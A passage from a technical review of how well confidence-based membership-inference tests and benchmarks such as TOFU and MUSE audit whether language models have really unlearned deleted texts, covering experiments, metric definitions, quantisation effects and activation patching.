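Computation remains the main obstacle to running any of these tests on a commercial model. The Hubble project used about 200,000 hours of GPU time to train a few dozen models at most, and the full version of LiRA would require more than a hundred models for a single audit. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Krčo and colleagues try to estimate how well LiRA would work against a given model without training shadow models. They use the spread of the model's own losses on training texts and on unseen ones. The estimate applies to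 the model as a whole, so a customer can't use it to learn anything about her email. But an auditor could use it to judge in advance whether LiRA would detect enough on that model for a pass to be informative.

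## Tests on fine-tuned language models with known deletions

Fine-tuning on a text leaves more for an audit to detect than pretraining, in which a text used once leaves a barely measurable trace. Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it without some of the texts and check an audit against the retrained model. These experiments are the strongest evidence that confidence-based audits carry over from classifiers. The best audits rank texts well, but their scores are hard to use for judging a single text.

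### IAM on Llama 2

Wang and colleagues tested IAM on Meta's Llama 2 7B. IAM scores how far an unlearned model lies between a shadow model and the original. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for five epochs on BBC news articles published after its release, so the base model could not have seen them. They then randomly chose 33.7% of the articles as the forget set and fine-tuned a new copy of Llama 2 on the rest. They split the articles into 256-token passages, with 2,611 in the forget set and 5,142 in the retain set, and scored each passage separately.

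The shadow model was CroissantLLM, a public model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on English and French text. It differs from Llama 2 in size, architecture and training data, but it didn't have to be trained for the audit. The auditor only has to run each passage through three existing models, which takes far less compute than fine-tuning.

### Why the confidence scale is flipped

IAM's response, $r = -\log(-\log p)$, stretches the scale near a confidence of 1, where the photographs that are hardest to audit lie. A language model's confidence in a text is much lower. Wang and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as typical for training text and less than 0.03 for unseen text, so the difficult cases crowd together near 0, where the response changes little. They therefore replace $p$ with $1-p$:

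$$r_{\text{text}} = -\log(-\log(1-p))$$

| Confidence $p$ | Mean loss | Original response | Flipped response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 4.60 |
| 0.03 | 3.51 | −1.25 | 3.49 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | −0.83 | 2.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.25 | −0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 | −1.53 |

Between confidences of 0.01 and 0.10, the original response changes by 0.69 and the flipped one by 2.35. Flipping also gives a more confident model a lower response, so Wang and colleagues subtract the final score from 1.

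For the small values of $p$ that matter for text, $-\log(1-p)$ is close to $p$, so the flipped response $r_{\text{text}}$ is close to the mean loss, $-\log p$. IAM therefore roughly measures where the unlearned model's mean loss on a text falls between the losses of the shadow model and the original. Because the score averages over tokens, a short secret in a long passage will hardly affect it.

### How well the scores rank passages

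The next table gives the AUC for separating retained from deleted passages, and the Spearman correlation with the degree of learning in partly trained models.

| Method | AUC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count control | 0.541 | 0.04 |
| Plain loss | 0.875 | 0.39 |
| Loss adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.893 | 0.41 |
| RMIA | 0.928 | 0.51 |
| LiRA | 0.930 | 0.43 |
| IAM | 0.936 | 0.51 |

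The word-count control uses only the words in a passage, not the language model, so any difference in date or topic between the deleted and retained articles would have helped it. It did little better than guessing, so almost all of IAM's success must come from how fine-tuning changed the model.

IAM's AUC is higher here than on any of the four classifier datasets. A random deleted passage scored above a random retained one only about 6% of the time, compared with a third on CIFAR-10. The choice of method contributed little to this, because IAM's lead over LiRA is not much larger than the variation between runs. Plain loss, which needs no shadow model, also did better here than on any image dataset.

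The results for partial forgetting are weaker. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps of fine-tuning and used these as stand-ins for partly unlearned models. IAM had a lower correlation than on CIFAR-100 (0.51 compared with 0.71) but a higher AUC, whereas the two measures had risen together on the image datasets. RMIA did as well as IAM in this test, although its correlation had been negative on two of the three image datasets.

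Some of the shortfall may come from the labels. The image classifiers trained for more than 100 passes, so their checkpoints were several passes apart. With only five passes over the news articles, some checkpoints probably fall mid-pass, when the model has trained on some articles once more than others. If all articles get the same "true" score at that point, as all photographs did in the image test, even a perfect audit would appear to rank them wrongly.

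Wang and colleagues did not apply any approximate unlearning method that changes the weights of Llama 2. The high AUC therefore shows that IAM can detect a true deletion, but not that it can measure what remains after approximate unlearning.

### What a correct deletion scores

An IAM score of 0 is supposed to mean complete forgetting, but the deleted passages still averaged 0.33 after true retraining. The table shows this and the results of two attempts to imitate unlearning with prompts alone. Wang and colleagues rescaled the LiRA and RMIA scores to run from 0 to 1.

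| Model | Passages | LiRA | RMIA | IAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | retained | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Retrained | deleted | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Original, told to act as if it had forgotten | retained | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Original, told to act as if it had forgotten | "deleted" | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Original, shown a corrupted copy first | retained | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Original, shown a corrupted copy first | "deleted" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.91 |

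For classifiers, Wang and colleagues treated any forgotten sample with a score above 0.1 as under-unlearned. The deleted passages' scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, that threshold would flag about nine in ten correct deletions as failures. A threshold of 0.6 would work much better, wrongly flagging about 7% of deleted passages and wrongly passing about 14% of retained ones. But choosing 0.6 requires scores from a retrained model, which the provider would not normally have.

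The choice of shadow model probably causes much of the problem. A score near 0 means that the unlearned model is about as confident as CroissantLLM, a smaller model not fine-tuned on this news collection. The retrained Llama 2 is larger and had learned the subjects and style of BBC news from thousands of other passages, so it should predict an unseen BBC article better than CroissantLLM does. A copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on different BBC articles would probably set a better zero point for the score. Training it would take about as much computation as retraining, but the provider could reuse it for many requests.

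The poor calibration may not be specific to language models. The retrained classifiers that scored 0.01 on forgotten samples had been retrained without a whole class, which makes forgetting easy to detect. Deleting random photographs from a classifier's training data is a closer comparison, but the threshold of 0.1 did not come from tests of that kind.

RMIA has the opposite problem. Its average for deleted passages is 0.02, close to the ideal, but retained passages average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so many of them also score near zero. A provider who used a low threshold would rarely fail a correct deletion but might also pass texts that the model still retains. LiRA's averages for deleted and retained passages differ by only 0.07, even though its AUC is 0.930.

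### Telling the model to act as if it had forgotten

A provider might try to satisfy a deletion request by adding an instruction to the prompt. Wang and colleagues told the model, before each passage, that it had no knowledge of the BBC news dataset and that it should not reveal this instruction. In another version, they preceded each passage with a copy in which half of the characters were replaced at random. Neither version changed the model's weights.

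IAM gave the supposedly deleted passages an average of 0.90 or 0.91, far above the 0.33 for real deletion and slightly above the retained passages. This is correct, because the model had forgotten nothing. The instruction may change how the model answers a question about the news, but it hardly changes the probabilities of an article's tokens when the auditor supplies the article. An audit that only reads the model's answers could therefore miss that the passages had not been forgotten.

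The instruction is the more convincing test because half of the characters in the corrupted copy are still correct, and they might help even a model that had never seen the article to predict it. Like IAM, LiRA and RMIA pass. They give "deleted" and retained passages nearly identical averages under both prompts, which suggests that no deletion took place. Their rescaled values may not be comparable across models, so comparing passages within each model is safer.

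### An attack carried over from classifiers

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cover 21 attacks and defences, 10 unlearning methods and 11 datasets in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*. They conclude that attacks built for classifiers also perform strongly on language models, and vice versa.

For membership inference, the claim is based on a single attack on classifiers. The attacker trains shadow models, unlearns some samples from them, and records the models' predictions before and after. A small classifier then learns to distinguish the deleted samples from samples that were never in the training data. On image classifiers that unlearned samples by retraining, this attack had an AUC of 0.60 on chest X-rays, 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on CelebA (celebrity faces). A baseline that queried only the original model had AUCs between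 0.48 and 0.52.

Qian and colleagues then applied the attack to GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, and compared it with an attack designed for language models. They plot the results as a curve and describe the performance as high, but don't give an AUC in the text. One attack on one small model is weak evidence for a general claim, and the attack's results on classifiers were modest.

Like the before-and-after attack of Fu and colleagues, the attack can detect that someone deleted a sample even when the deletion was perfect, so it doesn't test whether the deletion worked, as an audit would. For an auditor, it shows only that a change in a language model's predictions can contain information about which texts were removed.

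### Detecting forgotten facts without knowing the answers

Auditors did much worse in a contest at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026) describe the task in *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*. Their dataset covers 800 fictional actors in Italian, Spanish, French and German, with 20 facts about each. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on only some of these facts, then applied one of five approximate unlearning methods. Contestants received a model and questions such as where an actor was born, and had to label each fact as retained, forgotten or never used. In the harder version, facts about the same actor could have different labels.

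Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, based their entry on confidence. They had the model generate a short answer, always taking the most likely token, and recorded the raw scores it gave to every token in its vocabulary at each step. They summarised these scores with statistics such as the mean, spread and entropy, and trained standard classifiers on the summaries.

The contest scored methods by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 combines the share of a method's verdicts for that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the method finds. In the dataset, 64% of the facts are retained, 16% are forgotten and 20% were never used. The last two rows of the table follow from those proportions.

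| Method, single facts | Macro-F1, 1B model | Macro-F1, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.335 | 0.334 |
| Berta and Cerquitelli | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Guessing in proportion to the labels | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Always answering "retained" | 0.260 | 0.260 |

The best team did no better than guessing each label at random in proportion to how often it occurs. Berta and Cerquitelli beat the organisers' baseline, but that baseline was barely better than calling every fact retained, so the result is weak evidence for their conclusion that confidence provides a useful signal. The best team's F1 for retained facts was about 0.66, while guessing would give 0.64 because most facts were retained. This small difference gives little support to Savelli and colleagues, who describe retained facts as comparatively easy to identify because the F1 for that label was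 high. When contestants could combine all 20 questions about an actor, the best macro-F1 rose only to 0.356.

Part of the task was impossible by design. After perfect unlearning, a model responds to a forgotten fact exactly as it would to one it was never trained on, so no test can separate them. But an auditor who recognised every retained fact and guessed between the other labels would still score about 0.67, so this limit explains only part of the failure.

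The inputs probably explain more. Wang and colleagues had the deleted articles and measured the model's confidence in their exact words. The contestants had only questions, so Berta and Cerquitelli measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it produced, which can be high even when the answer, such as a birthplace, is wrong. The contestants also lacked the original model and a base model's scores for comparison. A provider handling a deletion request usually has both, along with the deleted text. The contest is therefore weak evidence against audits by the provider, but a serious warning for outsiders who want to check a single fact without knowing what the training data contained.

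### Detectors trained on other fine-tuned models

An outsider who has the text and the base model is in a much better position. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) used no shadow models of the target. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows which texts it was fine-tuned on, so the researchers could produce as many labelled examples as they wanted. They fine-tuned 10 models on three text collections and trained a small neural network, Learned Transfer MIA (LT-MIA), to recognise the training texts. For each token, the network receives 154 numbers that describe the fine-tuned model's predictions, the base model's predictions and how the two differ.

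LT-MIA was then tested on models and datasets absent from its training data. On seven other transformers, the usual design for language models, its average AUC was 0.908. Using loss alone gave 0.622 on the same tests, and subtracting the base model's loss raised that to 0.760. On three models with different designs, LT-MIA's AUC was between 0.936 and 0.972, although all its training examples came from transformers. On program code, it averaged 0.865 after training only on ordinary text.

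Variety in the training examples mattered more than their number. The AUC on new combinations of model and dataset was 0.796 when all 18,000 training examples came from one combination, and 0.860 when the same number were spread over 30. Performance fell most when Ilić and colleagues scrambled the group of inputs that compared the fine-tuned model with its base.

This is a stronger form of transfer than IAM's, because an auditor can train the detector once and use it on many models. But each AUC comes from ranking texts within a single model, so a high average doesn't mean that one threshold works for all of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, LT-MIA found only 37.5% of the training texts on the transformers.

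Ilić and colleagues suggest that copyright holders, developers and regulators could use the detector, but they did not test it on unlearned models. The detector's examples came from models that had either trained on a text or not. An approximate unlearning method can leave a model unlike either, for example with an abnormally high loss on the forget set, and the detector might misclassify it. The detector also needs the probabilities for the full vocabulary and a base model with the same architecture, which rules out most commercial services that offer only a chat window.

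### Why fine-tuning favours the audit

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) measures several of the reasons with EZ-MIA, the attack that uses only the tokens where the model's top guess is wrong. At those tokens, it compares the total increase in log-probability after fine-tuning with the total decrease.

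The AUC falls as the fine-tuning dataset grows. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it was 0.870 after fine-tuning on 10,000 texts, 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. Each text has less influence on the model when the dataset is larger.

Repeated training passes also make training texts easier to detect, but one pass can be enough. On GPT-2-XL, the attack's AUC rose from 0.895 after the first pass to 0.957 after the third, and the share of training texts it found at a 1% false positive rate rose from 54% to 90%. Wang and colleagues trained for five passes, which may have made their test unusually easy. In the LT-MIA experiments, Llama 2 7B trained for at most three passes, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest loss on unseen text. Plain loss had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.67 in those experiments, compared with 0.875 on the BBC articles, although the datasets and passage lengths also differed.

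Texts used for fine-tuning also come near the end of training, unless the developer continues training on something else. In the pretraining experiments, texts from near the end left the clearest trace. None of the fine-tuning experiments described here measured how quickly the trace would fade with further training.

With the known base model, the auditor can check what the model predicted before it was fine-tuned on the text. When Ilić and colleagues replaced GPT-2-XL's own base model with the smaller DistilGPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.789. The comparison is less useful if the base model had already been trained on the text. LT-MIA had an AUC of 0.988 for Llama 2 on a collection of news articles but only 0.781 on Wikipedia text, which was probably in the pretraining data.

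The fine-tuning method can matter as much as any of this. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On the same news collection, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.999 against a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and 0.840 against a LoRA version. On the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 0.993 and 0.553. An audit may therefore have almost no signal to detect, even in a fine-tuned model.

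### Which deletion requests resemble these tests

These tests most closely match the situation of a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents, such as a clinic using patient letters or a retailer using support emails. When a patient or customer withdraws her data, the company knows the base model, has the exact text, and probably made several passes over a fairly small collection. The situation is similar when a publisher ends a licence for its articles, except that the base model may already have been trained on the same articles from the web. A comparison with the base model would then cover only what fine-tuning added, and the model could pass even if it still retained the articles from pretraining.

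EZ-MIA may have more trouble with emails than with news. Ilić and colleagues tested it on the public archive of internal email from Enron, a collapsed energy company. On two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.89 and 0.87, but at a false positive rate of 1% the attack found only about 3% of the training texts. Business emails contain many signatures and quoted replies that can appear in both training and unseen texts, which might explain why some unseen texts scored high. In a separate test on news, the unseen texts that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged were much shorter than average, at 94 tokens against 363. A short message that the provider really has deleted may therefore be more likely to fail the audit.

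In these cases, the company often doesn't need approximate unlearning. Ilić and colleagues report that each of their fine-tuning runs, including the evaluation, took less than an hour on one GPU. A company with a collection of that size can fine-tune again without the customer's emails, which is exact unlearning as far as the fine-tuning data is concerned. The audit is then most useful to someone who doesn't trust the company's word, such as the customer or a regulator, if they can get the model's token probabilities. Someone whose blog post was one of billions of pages in a pretraining corpus needs an audit far more, because the provider is unlikely to retrain for her, but these experiments provide little evidence about her case.

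## Benchmarks that score forgetting metrics against models that never saw the data

Fine-tuning on a small collection is usually easy to repeat, so a company can retrain its model without the data someone asks it to delete. Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, use the same approach. They fine-tune one copy of a language model on known texts and another on the same texts without the forget set, so researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. Both benchmarks use confidence to score forgetting over the whole forget set, not for individual texts. Later researchers used similar pairs of models to test the metrics themselves. Most confidence-based metrics were good at separating models trained on a set of facts from models that never saw them, but their results can change sharply when someone compresses an unlearned model or trains it further.

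### TOFU: comparing true answers with false ones

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A pretrained model cannot have learned about these fictional authors elsewhere. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs for five passes, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each, the retrained model is a fresh copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

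Fine-tuning raises the probability of an answer's exact wording as well as of the fact it contains. To reduce the effect of wording, the benchmark uses a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers written in the same form. The truth ratio for a question $q$ is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

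where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is a per-token confidence. One question concerns the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes. The paraphrase gives historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives romance in an otherwise identical sentence. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.60 in the paraphrase and an average of 0.15 in the wrong answers. The truth ratio is then 0.25. A model that never saw the fact might have 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9. If a model simply gets better or worse at predicting sentences of this form, both halves of the fraction change together and the ratio stays about the same.

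Maini and colleagues calculate the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. They compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r) \right|$$

Here $F(r)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $r$. The test converts $D$ into a p-value, which the benchmark calls forget quality. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally means that the distributions differ. Comparing a Llama 2 trained on all the authors with one retrained without 20 of them gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. None of the four unlearning methods in the original study raised the p-value above 0.05 when used to remove two authors, even after ten passes. With larger forget sets, some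 models reached a high forget quality but became unusable for other questions.

A high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and the chance of finding one depends on the number of questions. With 40 questions about two authors, $D$ can reach about 0.30 before the test rejects at the 5% level. With 400 questions about 20 authors, the limit is about 0.10. A method can therefore pass on the smaller forget set with a gap about three times the limit for the larger one.

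The test also ignores which question each ratio belongs to. If the retrained model has ratios of 0.3 and 0.9 on two questions and the unlearned model has 0.9 and 0.3, the distributions match exactly, although a sample-level audit would find a mismatch on both questions. Maini and colleagues considered a test of individual samples, which a 2023 unlearning competition had used for image models, but rejected it because it required more than 500 copies of the model.

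Forgetting scores also depend on the wording of the reference answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality changes considerably if the evaluator uses the original answers instead of the paraphrases. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes unlearned models whose probability, overlap and truth ratio scores on TOFU fell almost to zero while their responses still gave the information in other words.

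### MUSE: when low confidence counts as a leak

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real texts instead: the Harry Potter books, and BBC news articles published after Llama 2's training data was collected. The news articles are split at random into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set that no model trained on. If unlearning has worked, a membership test should separate forgotten articles from held-out ones as poorly as it would with the retrained model.

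Their test is Min-K% Prob, a predecessor of Min-K%++ that averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text. From its AUC they calculate

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}} \times 100\%.$$

The AUC here is the chance that the model predicts a random forgotten article *worse* than a random held-out one. This reverses the usual direction, so a model that fully remembers the forget set has an AUC near 0. The original model's AUC on the news articles was about 0, which gives a PrivLeak of −99.8%. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47. Lee and colleagues pass a model if its AUC is within 5% of the retrained model's, which here means between about 0.45 and 0.49.

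A large positive PrivLeak means that unlearning pushed confidence too low. One tested method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the probability of the forget set relative to the original model. Combined with further training on the retain set, it had a PrivLeak of 105.8%, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.97. Nearly every forgotten article had become less likely than articles the model had never seen. An attacker could look for unusually improbable articles and infer that they had been in the training data and were later unlearned.

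The same model could still answer questions about those articles. Its answers had an overlap score of 54.6 with the correct ones, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the retrained model. Unlearning had lowered the model's confidence in the articles' wording below that of the retrained model, but much of the information remained.

PrivLeak can also come close to zero when unlearning has badly damaged the model. On the news articles, plain reversed training on the forget set came nearest to a pass, at 5.2%, but the resulting model scored zero on questions about both the forgotten and the retained articles. A model this damaged probably predicts all news about equally poorly, so a membership test finds little difference between the forgotten and held-out articles. PrivLeak is therefore hard to interpret without a check on the model's other abilities.

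A PrivLeak of exactly 0% also doesn't mean that each article has been forgotten. For example, an unlearned model might predict 53 of the 100 articles it was meant to forget better than every held-out article, and the other 47 worse than every held-out article. The AUC would be 0.47, the same as for the retrained model, so PrivLeak would be 0%. But an attacker who looked for extreme values in both directions could pick out all 100.

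Despite these problems, PrivLeak is still in regular use. *GROM* (2026) presents a PrivLeak value of −0.22% on MUSE as evidence for a new unlearning method. *EvoMU* (2026) also uses the metric, but warns that Min-K% Prob is sensitive to how researchers split the data and can vary a lot between random samples. Researchers have also run audits on TOFU and MUSE based on the before–after gap.

### Testing the metrics on models with a known history

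In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), Dorna, Mekala and colleagues tested unlearning metrics by training 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, 30 with the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 without. They varied how the facts were presented so that a metric could not succeed by detecting a format. Of the models given the facts, some were trained on the original questions and answers, some on paraphrased answers and some on biographies. The models without the facts were trained on the other 180 authors, either alone or with false answers about the 20 authors or biographies of real celebrities. Each group used three datasets, with five learning rates and two stopping points for each.

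Dorna and colleagues define a metric's faithfulness as its AUC across these models, which is the chance that a random model trained on the facts scores higher than a random model trained without them. They also define robustness, for which they drew on about 400 unlearned models made with eight methods. They kept the models that had lost at most 20% of their general performance and that the metric in question rated as unlearned. They then did one of two things to each model. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, in this case 4 bits each, to save memory. Relearning trains the model on the forget set again for one pass. If $m$ is a score that rises with knowledge of the facts, then

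$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\ 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retrained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\ 1\right).$$

If a metric's score doubles after quantisation, $Q$ is 0.5. $R$ is low if the unlearned model's score recovers much faster than the score of a model trained on the facts for the first time. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it is high only if both are. A metric that always returns the same number would be perfectly robust but useless, and it would get no credit.

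They tested 12 metrics, including these:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, loss adjusted for compression | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
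| Membership inference, plain loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. If the model must be given the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it completes the rest correctly, the score is 0.75. The truth ratio in the table is a modified version, $p_{\text{true}}/(p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}})$, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher values indicating more knowledge. With a single wrong answer, it equals $1/(1+R_{\text{truth}})$.

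The truth ratio scores higher than plain probability on faithfulness (0.95 against 0.82), which fits the earlier evidence about confidence gaps. A model's confidence in an answer depends on its learning rate, the format of its training data and how predictable the sentence is, and these differ between the 60 models. The truth ratio removes much of that variation by comparing two answers within one model. ROUGE scores slightly lower than probability, perhaps because it counts overlapping words, and a model can match the standard phrases in an answer without having learned the fact.

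The metrics also differ in whether they penalise a method for overshooting, or removing more than retraining would. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by memorisation and general performance alone, gradient difference, which combines reversed training on the forget set with normal training on the retain set, came first. It scored 0.97 for removing memorised content, while the retrained model scored only 0.31. When they added membership inference scores, measured by closeness to the retrained model, gradient difference fell to last.

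### How rounding the weights can undo unlearning

The quantisation tests that gave membership inference low scores follow up an earlier finding. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used six methods to make models unlearn MUSE texts, then stored the models at 8 and 4 bits. The table shows PrivLeak on the news articles, in per cent.

| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
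|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed training | 40.4 | 39.5 | 24.5 |
| Reversed training, plus training on the retain set | 87.1 | 93.5 | −99.1 |
| NPO | 14.5 | 15.0 | −71.6 |
| NPO, plus training on the retain set | 107.2 | 106.3 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | – | −2.2 |

Three of the four unlearned models changed from confidence that was too low to confidence that was much too high. None of these models had been within MUSE's 5% band beforehand, so they went from failing in one direction to failing in the other, although Dorna and colleagues cite this study as a case in which a successful PrivLeak result flipped. A model that had passed would probably be just as vulnerable if unlearning had changed its weights as little.

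Quantisation erases small changes because it rounds each weight to the nearest step on a coarse scale. For a group of weights whose largest absolute value is 200, Zhang and colleagues give the step at $N$ bits as $200/2^{N-1}$, which is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change is lost. At 8 bits they become about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it remains. Unlearning methods tend to keep changes small to protect the model's other abilities. MUSE uses a learning rate of 0.00001, about a thirtieth of the rate Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. With the methods designed to protect other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

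It's debatable whether such a flip counts against the metric. PrivLeak may have described both models correctly, since confidence in the forgotten articles was low in the full-precision model and high in the 4-bit one. The flip does refute the stronger claim that the information had left the weights, because rounding adds no new information about the articles. A provider should therefore audit the version of the model it deploys, and audit again after any compression.

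PrivLeak scores also depend heavily on the details of a run. Zhang and colleagues got 40.4% for reversed training at full precision, compared with 5.2% for the same method in MUSE.

### Faithful but not robust, and the reverse

The truth ratio is the clearest case of a metric that is faithful but not robust. It separates the 60 known models almost perfectly, but the unlearned models it rated as successful recovered their scores quickly on relearning ($R = 0.43$). These results conflict less than they seem to, because none of the 60 models had gone through unlearning. Faithfulness only shows that a metric works on models that either trained on the facts or never saw them, and an approximate method can produce a model unlike either, with low scores and recoverable information. A membership attack on image classifiers had failed on partial forgetting in the same way. Researchers disagree about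 whether fast relearning proves that the information was still there.

Confidence in a paraphrased answer shows the opposite pattern, scoring only 0.71 for faithfulness but 0.98 for relearning. A metric that responds weakly to a model's knowledge of the facts is unlikely to rise much when the model relearns them, so high robustness is reassuring only if the metric is also faithful.

### Activation patching

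*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated and extended this test with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, again made from Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU. It also proposed the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), a metric that measures forgetting in the model's internal activations instead of in its final probabilities.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Activation patching copies one layer's activations from one model into another while both process the same text, and measures how the receiving model's prediction changes. In UDS, the receiving model is always the original one, which trained on the forget set and can use the information if the copied activations contain it. The score covers only the tokens that state the fact, such as "Historical Fiction",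 so the rest of the answer doesn't dilute it.

For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Copy layer $l$ from the *retrained* model into the original, and record the fall $\Delta^{(1)}_l$ in the average log-probability of the fact's tokens. A large fall means that the original model holds information at this layer that the retrained model lacks.
2. Keep only the layers where the fall exceeds 0.05.
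3. Copy the same layers from the *unlearned* model, and record the fall $\Delta^{(2)}_l$. If the information is gone, the fall should be as large as in step 1. If it is intact, there should be almost none.
4. Average the ratio of the two over the remaining layers, with more weight on layers that hold more information:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{(2)}_l / \Delta^{(1)}_l,\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l}$$

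Clipping keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model.

Lee, Kim and Jo show this on a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers, using a question whose answer is historical fiction. At layer 13, patching from the retrained model lowered the log-probability by 1.299, while patching from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.299, so only 23% of the information had gone. Over all layers the score was 0.209. The logit lens, a simpler technique that converts each layer's activations directly into token probabilities, gave 0.801 for the same question. Unlearning had apparently changed how the model encodes the fact, so direct reading failed, but the original model's later layers could still use it.

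The next table compares confidence-based metrics with the new one. "Min-K%, relative to retrained" is an unsigned version of PrivLeak, and CKA measures how similar the layers of two models are overall.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
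| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Min-K%, relative to retrained | 0.891 | 0.710 | 0.697 | 0.786 |
| Min-K% | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Plain loss | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 | 0.767 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The truth ratio ranked second of the 20 metrics for faithfulness, Min-K% ranked fourth, and plain loss ranked fifth. In the overall ranking, the truth ratio fell to sixteenth and Min-K% and plain loss fell to the middle, almost entirely because of relearning.

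The most surprising difference from the 2025 results concerns quantisation. Min-K% scored 0.923 here and 0.48 there. Lee, Kim and Jo changed the formula so that it also penalises a metric whose score *falls* after quantisation:

$$Q' = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|}{m_{\text{after}} + m_{\text{before}}}$$

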